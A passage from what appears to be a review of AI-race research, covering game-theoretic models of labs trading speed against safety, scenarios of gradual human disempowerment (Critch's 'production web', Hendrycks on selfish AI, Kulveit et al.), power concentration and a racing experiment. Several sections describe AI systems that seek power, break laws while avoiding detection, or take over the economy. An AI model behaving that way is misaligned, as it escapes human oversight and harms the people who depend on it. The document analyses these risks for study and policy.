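*N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total stakes. The first term, the hazard externality, is 3 × 0.25 per cent, or 0.75 per cent, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The second term, which Gan calls the contest, is about 7.5 per cent, because a lab that waits loses some of its chance of winning to its two rivals. The total is 8.3 per cent, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

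Gan then removes the two forces separately and together. The 37 months in the second row follow from the arrival formula.

| | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
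| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of its own hazard triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest. So the claim that commercial rivalry explains "over ninety percent" of the extra risk holds only if the contest is removed first.

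The figure of 69 months also depends on a strong assumption. It requires cutting research more than 800-fold while computing power grows to almost 2,900 times its starting level, so somebody would have to keep paying for that hardware for nearly six years while the AI models improved very slowly. A rule that allows at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, and in the mathematical model it leaves the risk at 47 per cent.

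### What Gan assumed and what he fitted

Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the hazard so that the model would reproduce it. The 18 months, the three companies and a 40 per cent risk under a stricter safety regime come from the same example. Because the 75 per cent is an input, the model's result isn't evidence that racing is that dangerous.

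The strength of the contest is also inferred from an assumption rather than measured. Gan assumed that racing labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into research, then looked for the value of κ that would lead them to choose that share. At that share, waiting another month would lower *H* by 8.3 per cent, yet the labs don't wait. Discounting and the hazard externality can explain why labs would forgo a reduction of up to only 0.75 per cent, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan points this out himself. The assumed speed also determines only the product of κ and π, so the same race could result from a large prize that depends weakly on timing or a small one that depends on it strongly.

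If the assumed risk of racing is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when removed first and 20 per cent when removed second. The average is 44 per cent, which makes the hazard externality the larger force. The common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

For some inputs, no value of κ makes labs choose 50 per cent. If the risk of racing is below about 11.8 per cent, labs would go faster than 50 per cent even without a prize, because another month of waiting adds too little safety. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 per cent, which is below that limit. He reasonably argues that the model's figure should be higher than theirs because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens, but this doesn't establish how much higher it should be.

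The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so a lab that hurries avoids more exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month is highest when labs put 16 per cent into research and falls beyond that. A lab whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better either to slow almost to zero or to go as fast as it could. The fit fails too if a year's pause leaves the risk above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the hazard comes from having systems in use.

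The labs can still race when the fit fails. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to nine or twelve months, they put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. When he varies one input at a time and keeps the assumed risk of racing at 25 per cent or more, removing the contest first closes between 69 and 96 per cent of the gap. At lower risks the contest's share drops quickly, to 58 per cent at a risk of 20 per cent, 35 at 15 and nothing at the 11.8 per cent limit. So the direction of his result holds over a fairly wide range of inputs only if racing is quite dangerous, and only within a model that gives labs no income from customers during the takeoff. That assumption is probably why the labs in the model are so willing to stop serving customers altogether.

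### One careful lab, open research and audits

In Gan's model, if Alder cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, Birch and Cedar slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If Alder cuts its research only to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three made the same cut. The model only partly supports Karnofsky's worry that rivals would welcome a cautious company's slowdown, because Birch and Cedar gain on Alder but also slow down somewhat.

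When the labs are nearly equal, rivals respond to one lab's small slowdown by also slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if the prize is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a very small cut by Alder would have almost no effect on the others.

Gan's most surprising result is that open source, which he defines as every lab immediately publishing all its findings about capabilities, removes both reasons to race. No lab can get ahead of the others, and because each lab's research moves the one shared frontier, each bears all of the hazard it adds. The labs therefore slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone having to enforce that pace. Real publication would achieve less, because a lab that publishes with a delay keeps a head start for that long, some research stays private, and foreign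 competitors can read the papers. The model also covers only the hazard of losing control over AI. It omits the risk that people would use published findings to do harm, which is one of the main objections to releasing advanced systems openly.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from speeding up as before and the race continues. The audits could still lower the risk if they led every lab to do more safety research. If the labs raised the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, and the labs would offset part of the benefit by raising research to 75 per cent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

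A fall of 21 percentage points is still more than Alder achieves by almost stopping its research. But the accord sets no safety share, so the 25 per cent is Gan's illustration and not a forecast, and the model doesn't estimate how well the audits would work. If the labs use 75 per cent of their computing power for research and 25 per cent for safety, they also have none left for customers, which no company that needs revenue would choose. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

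### Firms that can see each other slow down

Labs in Gan's model fix their research share for the whole takeoff, but real companies watch each other and can change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. More capability raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. The hazard depends only on the leading firm's capability and ends once both firms have stopped.

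If Alder and Birch each see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. Alder can stop once another step would raise a firm's profit by a smaller proportion than the chance of disaster it adds, because Birch will see that Alder has stopped and prefer to stop as well. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two level firms can continue until about 3.5, when the hazard is nearly twice as high.

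That limit can disappear if developers are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If Alder stops and Birch doesn't find out for a long time, Alder loses ground and still bears the risk that Birch creates. When the average delay is long enough, both racing forever is an equilibrium, and a catastrophe is then certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second and waits for proof that the other has already stopped.

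The two firms may also doubt each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that would both stop at once if they trusted each other, but each suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. As monitoring gets faster, the moderate case can get worse before it gets better. A firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival is rational instead of stopping first, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately.

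*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down, pause and speed up again. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or public institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Danger begins when the leading firm passes the threshold, and it grows with the distance beyond it. Pacing here means keeping exactly level with the threshold.

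Suppose one unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that slows alone gives up ½ × 2 = 1. The outcome depends on how these two numbers compare with the effective hazard, a constant rate that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold. Below 0.5, both firms prefer racing and no agreement between them would hold, which is the deadlock described earlier. Between 0.5 and 1, they are in something like a stag hunt, where pacing and racing can both be equilibria. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms give up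 less growth by pacing.

Firms that care only about profit may restrain themselves without a regulator if the danger to their profits is high enough and safety research keeps up. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much, and the firms race even if they follow the strategy that would have kept them in step at the start. Because the firms ignore everyone else's losses, they can also accept a danger that the public would not.

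Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm deploys a new model after a fixed lag, and that its rival sees the model only then. During the lag, the firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival's response won't remove. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that firms can keep pace only if the lag is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. At low hazard they can't keep pace however short the lag is, and at high hazard they can whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies could shorten the lag.

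This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge was usually dangerous. But in their model, a team learns how close its rival is just before making a single irreversible choice, whereas in the newer models a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back and can respond. An evaluator who published a detailed ranking of every company's secret systems would provide both kinds of knowledge, and none of these models covers the combined effect. Fudenberg and Koh also point to work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) on how developers invest in safety when they have unequal capabilities and incomplete information about them. Alder and Birch's situation is closer to this than to complete ignorance or complete knowledge.

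### How many firms, and what wins customers

More competitors generally mean more danger in these models, but the reasons differ. In Gan's model, going from two to three to four labs raises the share of computing power spent on research from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent, because each new lab is one more rival to take the prize from. The risk rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, each may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five labs.

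Gan also gives every new lab its own computing power, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of doom once a firm reaches it, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources and cautious public competitors can help in some circumstances, so it isn't safe to recommend a merger or a cap on computing power without knowing the market.

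Competition can also push firms towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice. Each agency pays for the accidents its chatbot causes, so extra safety training lowers its costs.

An example using Tsoy's profit formula shows why competition helps safety. Suppose two agencies have costs of 0.4 per sale in a market of size 1,000, and their services are partial substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). Each earns about 58. If one cuts its costs to 0.3 through safer AI, its profit before paying for the training rises to 86 and its rival's falls to 51. The safer agency gains 28, but their combined profit rises by only 22, because some of its gain comes from its rival. Each agency therefore invests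 more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Gan's labs also take business from each other, but by entering the market early.

In the model, the provider isn't liable for accidents and may invest too little because the agencies keep part of the benefit. Adding minimum safety standards to the model raises investment, though strict standards can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that extra training data can reduce. The result applies where firms bear the losses from their own accidents and customers can reward careful firms. It offers little reassurance about a disaster that would hit every firm at once.

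All these models assume that developers calculate their best response to their rivals, whereas in evolutionary models they can copy whoever is doing well. The table shows how much the conclusions depend on more specific assumptions.

| Model | Assumption | Conclusion it produces | If the assumption changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose safety once and can't react | Total ignorance of capabilities is safest | When firms can react, seeing a rival's restraint can sustain it |
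| Gan | Racing carries a 75% risk, and racing labs put 50% into research | The contest explains 91% of the extra risk if removed first | At a 25% risk it explains 69%; below about 11.8% the fit fails |
| Gan | Every finding reaches every lab at once | Open source slows labs as much as a common rule | Delays and private research bring back part of the contest |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Firms see at once when a rival stops for good | The race ends at a definite point | With slow enough news, both may race until disaster |
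| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Firms can change speed, and safety progress keeps fairly close | High enough danger lets selfish firms pace themselves | If safety is far behind, they race; if capabilities are hidden, pacing may fail |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms share a fixed pool of resources | More firms put more of the pool into speed | In Gan's model, where each lab brings its own computing power and hazard, research per lab can fall |
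| Tsoy | Firms pay for their own accidents, and none is catastrophic | Competition among the provider's customers raises their safety investment | The result doesn't cover disasters that all firms share |

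## Arguments about societies that come to depend on competing AI systems

The models in the previous section deal mainly with the race to build advanced AI. Other arguments deal with the years afterwards, when AI systems already run companies, advise ministers and write much of what people read. In these arguments, people lose control gradually. Competitors hand one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they can't take the decisions back. These arguments have no equations to vary, but each rests on a few premises that we can write down and question separately.

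### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts two jobs. One is to persuade a man called Bob to vote for Alice, which you can do by trying many messages and counting which ones work. The other is to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, and no quick count can tell you whether you have succeeded. The first part of the essay argues roughly as follows:

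1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and badly for other goals.
2. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.
3. States that hold back from using AI in this way fall behind.
4. People correct a measure when it stops tracking what they want, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so machines take over that job as well.
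5. Society's direction then depends on the pursuit of measurable goals and no longer on what people intend.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Suppose the bank uses Alder's system to approve loans and scores it on repayments within a year. The system learns to pick customers who will repay by borrowing elsewhere, and a regulator notices and changes the rule. People have long coped with bad measures like this one, but Christiano claims that they will lose the ability to do so.

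One reply is that regulators will have AI too. A system clever enough to find a loophole should be able to explain it, and a society with fairly trustworthy AI could use it to undo earlier damage. Christiano's essay mostly assumes this isn't possible, because it describes what happens if technical alignment fails. He thought it more likely that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he later said that the damage becomes permanent mainly through misaligned systems that seek power. So his argument only partly supports the worry that competition would cause harm even if every system did what its operator wanted.

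### An economy that runs without people

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes a catastrophe for which no single person or system is responsible. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web". It starts when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Rival software companies turn it into management assistants that recommend more profitable decisions based on a firm's cash flow, work and messages. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their job, including settling quarrels among staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

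The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade with one another. Together they supply materials, land, buildings, electricity and robots that can make almost anything, so they need nothing from firms outside the group. One of them builds an engineering assistant that improves the management assistant. Within a few years, the workers at most of these firms have left with generous retirement packages, replaced by software and robots. Banks are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on.

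Customers are delighted because goods are plentiful and cheap. This also means nobody can win an antitrust case, which would require showing that consumers are worse off. The firms' boards are worried, but they can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep producing, and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, until nobody can survive.

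Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them or decline. In the fastest, automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories by the second year. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant will get there whoever is in front, and even if one person wanders off for a while. Aligning or closing one firm therefore may not be enough. The argument behind the story is this:

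1. Competition makes firms hand decisions to faster systems, whichever firm or profession goes first.
2. Automated firms can supply one another, so they stop needing people.
3. The owners would prefer to slow down but fail to agree on it.
4. Firms that put everything into growth outgrow firms that spend something on people.
5. Firms that do nothing for people therefore end up with the resources that people need to live.

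Christiano disputed the third and fourth premises. He argued that if Alder's system is aligned with its shareholders' interests, it will tell the board when things are going badly, and if water runs short, it will work as hard to secure water as it did to build factories. Critch answered that the board will already have told the system to act too fast for such conversations, because the other boards have done the same. He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small errors compound. A system that makes each decision correctly 99.99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting 10,000 decisions in a row right, though this matters only if the errors accumulate uncorrected. Owners may also give the wrong orders, since a firm can raise its share price by poisoning a river that its own shareholders drink from.

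The fourth premise depends on how much a firm loses by looking after people. Suppose Alder's rival reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year. If Alder sets aside 1 per cent of its returns for people, it grows by 19.8 per cent a year, and after 50 years it is 92 per cent of the rival's size. If it sets aside a quarter, it grows by 15 per cent a year and ends up at 12 per cent. Christiano expected the loss to be very small. Critch agreed about the long run but thought that ignoring people would bring a much larger advantage early on, when the fastest firms are taking over. Neither had data. Even at 12 per cent of its rival's size, Alder could keep its shareholders alive if the law protected its property, so the conclusion also requires that someone seizes the property or that richer firms outbid people for land and energy.

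### Which systems companies copy

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of evolution:

1. AI systems differ, some spread more than others, and new systems resemble the ones that spread.
2. Competition among companies and states decides which ones spread, because it weakens the safety measures that might otherwise decide.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
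4. The most influential systems will therefore be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

"Selfish" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies it to any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless is selfish in this sense, even if it doesn't know what a human is. This broad definition makes the third premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because much ordinary automation would count as selfish.

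Hendrycks compares a system that never breaks the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it should usually earn more. Suppose one system in a hundred is of the second kind, and the ratio of the second kind to the first rises by 5 per cent each time companies replace their systems. The second kind will make up half the total after about 94 replacements, which takes nearly a century if companies replace systems every year and about eight years if they do it every month. Hendrycks emphasises that AI generations could be far shorter than a month. But if fines and lost customers cost more than the lawbreaking earns, the second kind will die out instead. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and whether that premise holds depends on what the market rewards.

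In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that even a fiercely competitive market need not produce selfish AI systems, because engineers and customers can select for obedience, as breeders selected for docility in domestic animals. They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they think it resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild. Engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change, redesign systems in large steps, and borrow ideas from rivals. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

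*What Does AI Want?*, by Boudry, describes a paper on "evolvable AI" by three biologists and AI scholars who reject this reassurance, and Boudry has written a reply. A separate argument holds that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain power, with or without natural selection. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says this argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

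Domestication protects the owner better than it protects anyone else. People bred guard dogs to obey their masters and frighten strangers. If Alder's customers choose the system that serves them best, they may well get an obedient one that is good at shifting burdens onto other people. The breeding analogy gives no reason to expect otherwise unless law or public opinion makes customers bear those burdens themselves.

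### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broadest of these arguments, starting from the question of why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do.

1. These systems now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't work without human labour and thought.
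3. AI replaces that labour and thought, because competitors who refuse it fall behind.
4. Where the systems already reward harm to people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. When one system stops serving people, it helps to push the others the same way.
6. People therefore lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of the economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Firms sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and firms will make things for whoever has it. People might still live comfortably on shares or state payments but lose their say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

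Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can create and spread ideas without human followers, which weakens that limit. The evidence so far is slight. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, the text entered training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small.

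Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less, and their governments tend to be less accountable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and ministries, however, and there has never been a state that needed nobody, so we can't observe what would happen in one. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of examples also makes the dependence hard to appreciate.

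Law, property and voting might protect people even if nobody needs their work. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that a permanent underclass can't last in a democracy, because a government whose voters are suffering will have to respond, and fear or dislike of AI unites American voters of both parties. Owning shares in the firms that run on AI could also protect households. As a counterexample, Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

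Their main answer to such proposals is the fifth premise. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI's influence on culture, it gains power over what people hear. Giving voters more control over the government also gives more influence over it to whatever has shaped their opinions. Companies can also turn profits into political and cultural influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

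The tobacco example also counts against them, because governments and public opinion eventually turned against smoking. Kulveit and colleagues say that the links between these systems do not inherently help or harm human interests. The links could therefore spread a recovery as easily as a decline, and the argument needs the competitive incentives of the third premise to explain why decline would prevail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed people for some of the work, people would keep some bargaining power.

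### Noticing the harm and turning back

All these arguments also require that people fail to reverse course. Christiano expected real disagreement about whether anything was wrong, because people would be getting richer for a while. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that it would eventually be too late to reverse course, because almost all those active in the world would oppose it, and by then they would mostly be AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who judged by their own pay would notice the problem late.

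Barak contrasts the fast response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and is unsure which the response to AI will resemble. A harm that is gradual, widely spread and politically disputed looks more like climate change. If AI spreads slowly, as some researchers expect, people will have longer to act, though each year's change will also be easier to overlook. Competition also makes it harder to act, because a country that reduces its dependence on AI when others don't may lose wealth and power to them.

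### The opposite danger

So far, competition has been the problem, but it also protects people, because someone whom one powerful organisation mistreats can turn to another. The argument that AI could leave too little competition goes like this:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power now needs many helpers, and some of them will refuse, resign or tell the press.
2. Obedient AI can replace those helpers and will do none of these things.
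3. If only a few people control the best systems, courts, journalists and political opponents can't keep up with them.
4. A small group could therefore take power and keep it.

The first two premises repeat what Kulveit and colleagues say about the state. Success in technical alignment makes the second more likely to be true. Barak gives the example of a government ordering a data centre full of AI tax inspectors to go after its opponents. He adds that American law doesn't anticipate what AI can do in mass surveillance, and that the legislature and the courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive.

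Barak thinks that training AI systems to have good character, so that they refuse such orders, is useful but can't be the main defence, because a model working on classified material has too little information about the outside world to recognise a plot, and governments will press for models that refuse less. He also wouldn't want an AI that leaks secrets on its own judgement. He would rather give strong AI systems to oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens so that they can watch the government.

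The case for competition therefore depends on the third premise. Barak is wary of remedies that reduce competition among AI providers, limit advanced AI to a chosen few or hand more control to a supposedly good AI. He accepts safety restrictions if they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks. His employer sells AI to the public and so has an interest in wide access, though he writes in a personal capacity.

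Having several AI providers doesn't guarantee protection against abuse. If one refuses to sell a government surveillance agents and another agrees, competition has made the abuse easier. Competition helps more when a newspaper or a court can buy a system about as good as the government's. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that a world with several AI powers tends to be safer than a world with one. But the paper is about AI systems that seek power for themselves, so it doesn't show how many companies a regulator should license.

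### Remedies that work against each other

Suppose a government worries mainly about the race and lets Alder, Birch and Cedar merge. The pressure to hurry falls, as it does in Gan's model when there are fewer labs, but the merged company now controls systems that nobody else can match. If the government instead worries about concentrated power and helps ten more companies build advanced AI, there are more checks on each company, but also more rivals under pressure to hurry.

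A common rule avoids part of this conflict because it can slow all the companies without reducing their number. Someone must still enforce it, and Barak warns that very intrusive inspection could concentrate power. A pause might also preserve the current leaders' advantage, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the countries that had already tested weapons. If the pause stopped new models but not sales, companies might compete even harder for customers while it lasted. Barak still wants a verified pause to remain an option.

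Both dangers can also occur together. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and stops the public release of new models. The best systems then serve only the labs' own research and national security. China starts a secret programme in response, and one side eventually thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Fewer people control AI in this scenario, but the race is more dangerous than before.

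Both dangers are compatible with years of economic growth, cheap goods and rising wages, so these would be poor measures of either one. Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount it spends without supervision. They track how much people have handed over to AI, but not whether people could take it back. Attempts to take it back would be more informative, and researchers can rehearse some of them in simulated markets.

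| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition stops people taking decisions back from AI | Firms restore human approval after a failure, lose customers and drop it again | Firms restore human approval and keep their customers |
| Markets favour AI systems that harm others | Such systems keep spreading after the harm becomes public | Fines and wary buyers drive them out |
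| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments that live on AI profits respond less to voters | Work earns a smaller share of income, but voters still win rights and services |
| Too few people will control AI | The best private systems pull further ahead of those that courts and journalists can use | Several providers stay close, and watchdogs use their systems to expose abuse |

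A government that stopped listening to voters would fit both of the last two claims. To tell which one applies, one would have to find out whether anyone in the government could still change its course. If a few leaders can but won't, they have concentrated power in their own hands. If the leaders want to change course but can't, because the country would fall behind its rivals or because nobody understands the systems well enough to redirect them, the cause is dependence on AI.

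## Experiments with people and AI agents in competitive games

Mathematical models of AI races and informal arguments about automated economies depend on assumptions about how competitors behave. Experimenters can test some of these assumptions by having people play a small competitive game and changing one rule at a time. The same game can test AI agents, meaning language models that a program repeatedly prompts for their next move.

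*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals still fail to achieve them. In conflict, agents with different goals make one another worse off, and in collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. These categories also apply to people. Two companies that race when both would prefer to wait are in conflict, and two that keep prices high together are colluding against their customers.

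### Two people in a race

The experiment closest to Alder and Birch's situation is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy" and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the other player was choosing.

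A safe move took the company forward 1 step and an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so races should last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

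At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. A player who finished second faced no such risk, however many unsafe moves they had made. For a player who won or tied, the chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had moved unsafely, multiplied by a maximum set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who won after six unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

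Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was about 28, and 44 per cent were South African.

### The failed predictions and the later finding

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict their unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Their choices in a separate gambling task were not significantly related to how they raced.

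Researchers added the 10 per cent version after people had behaved differently from what the original theory predicted. Players in this version moved unsafely 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than in the other two versions on a simple comparison. But the three versions ran in different months and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version, 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version. The gap is no longer significant once the analysis allows for such differences and for the influence that paired players have on each other. The result is weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

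The finding in the paper's title is exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after their predictions had failed. It needs a test with new players. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe move (the chance that a player makes one divided by the chance that they don't).

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8 (*e* to the power 0.607). A player who would otherwise have moved unsafely half the time therefore did so about 65 per cent of the time. This estimate applies to players in an average position whose own last move was safe.

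The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296. A player who would move unsafely half the time in an average position would do so about 43 per cent of the time one step further ahead, and 57 per cent of the time one step further behind. This is the evidence for the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development, and it is fragile. It barely reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. It also applies only to players who had just finished a round in which both moved safely. For a player who had just moved unsafely against a safe opponent, the same estimates imply that a lead slightly raises the odds of another unsafe move (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170). When the analysis estimates a single effect of position for all situations, the effect is small and in the opposite direction to the title's claim.

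The idea is still plausible. Fernández Domingos and Han cite older contest experiments in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward.

The evidence that players respond to their opponents is firmer, but it doesn't establish causation, because some pairs may have consisted of two bold people. With a separate baseline for each pair, the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. An experimenter could separate imitation from boldness by matching people with a programmed opponent that moves at random.

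We also can't learn from the game how people treat danger to others, because a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and there are no customers or bystanders. In most of the mathematical race models, by contrast, one developer's disaster ruins everyone. People might be more careful if their mistakes could hurt strangers, or less careful because they would bear only part of the loss.

### Copying successful players

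To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players copy whoever is doing well. A population of 100 players follows four rules: always move safely, always move unsafely, start safely and then copy the opponent's last move, or start unsafely and then copy. From time to time, one player compares their expected earnings with another's and adopts the other's rule with probability

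1 / (1 + exp[−β × (other's earnings − own earnings)])

Players nearly always copy whoever earns more if β is large, but copy almost regardless of earnings if it is close to zero. They also occasionally switch to a different rule at random.

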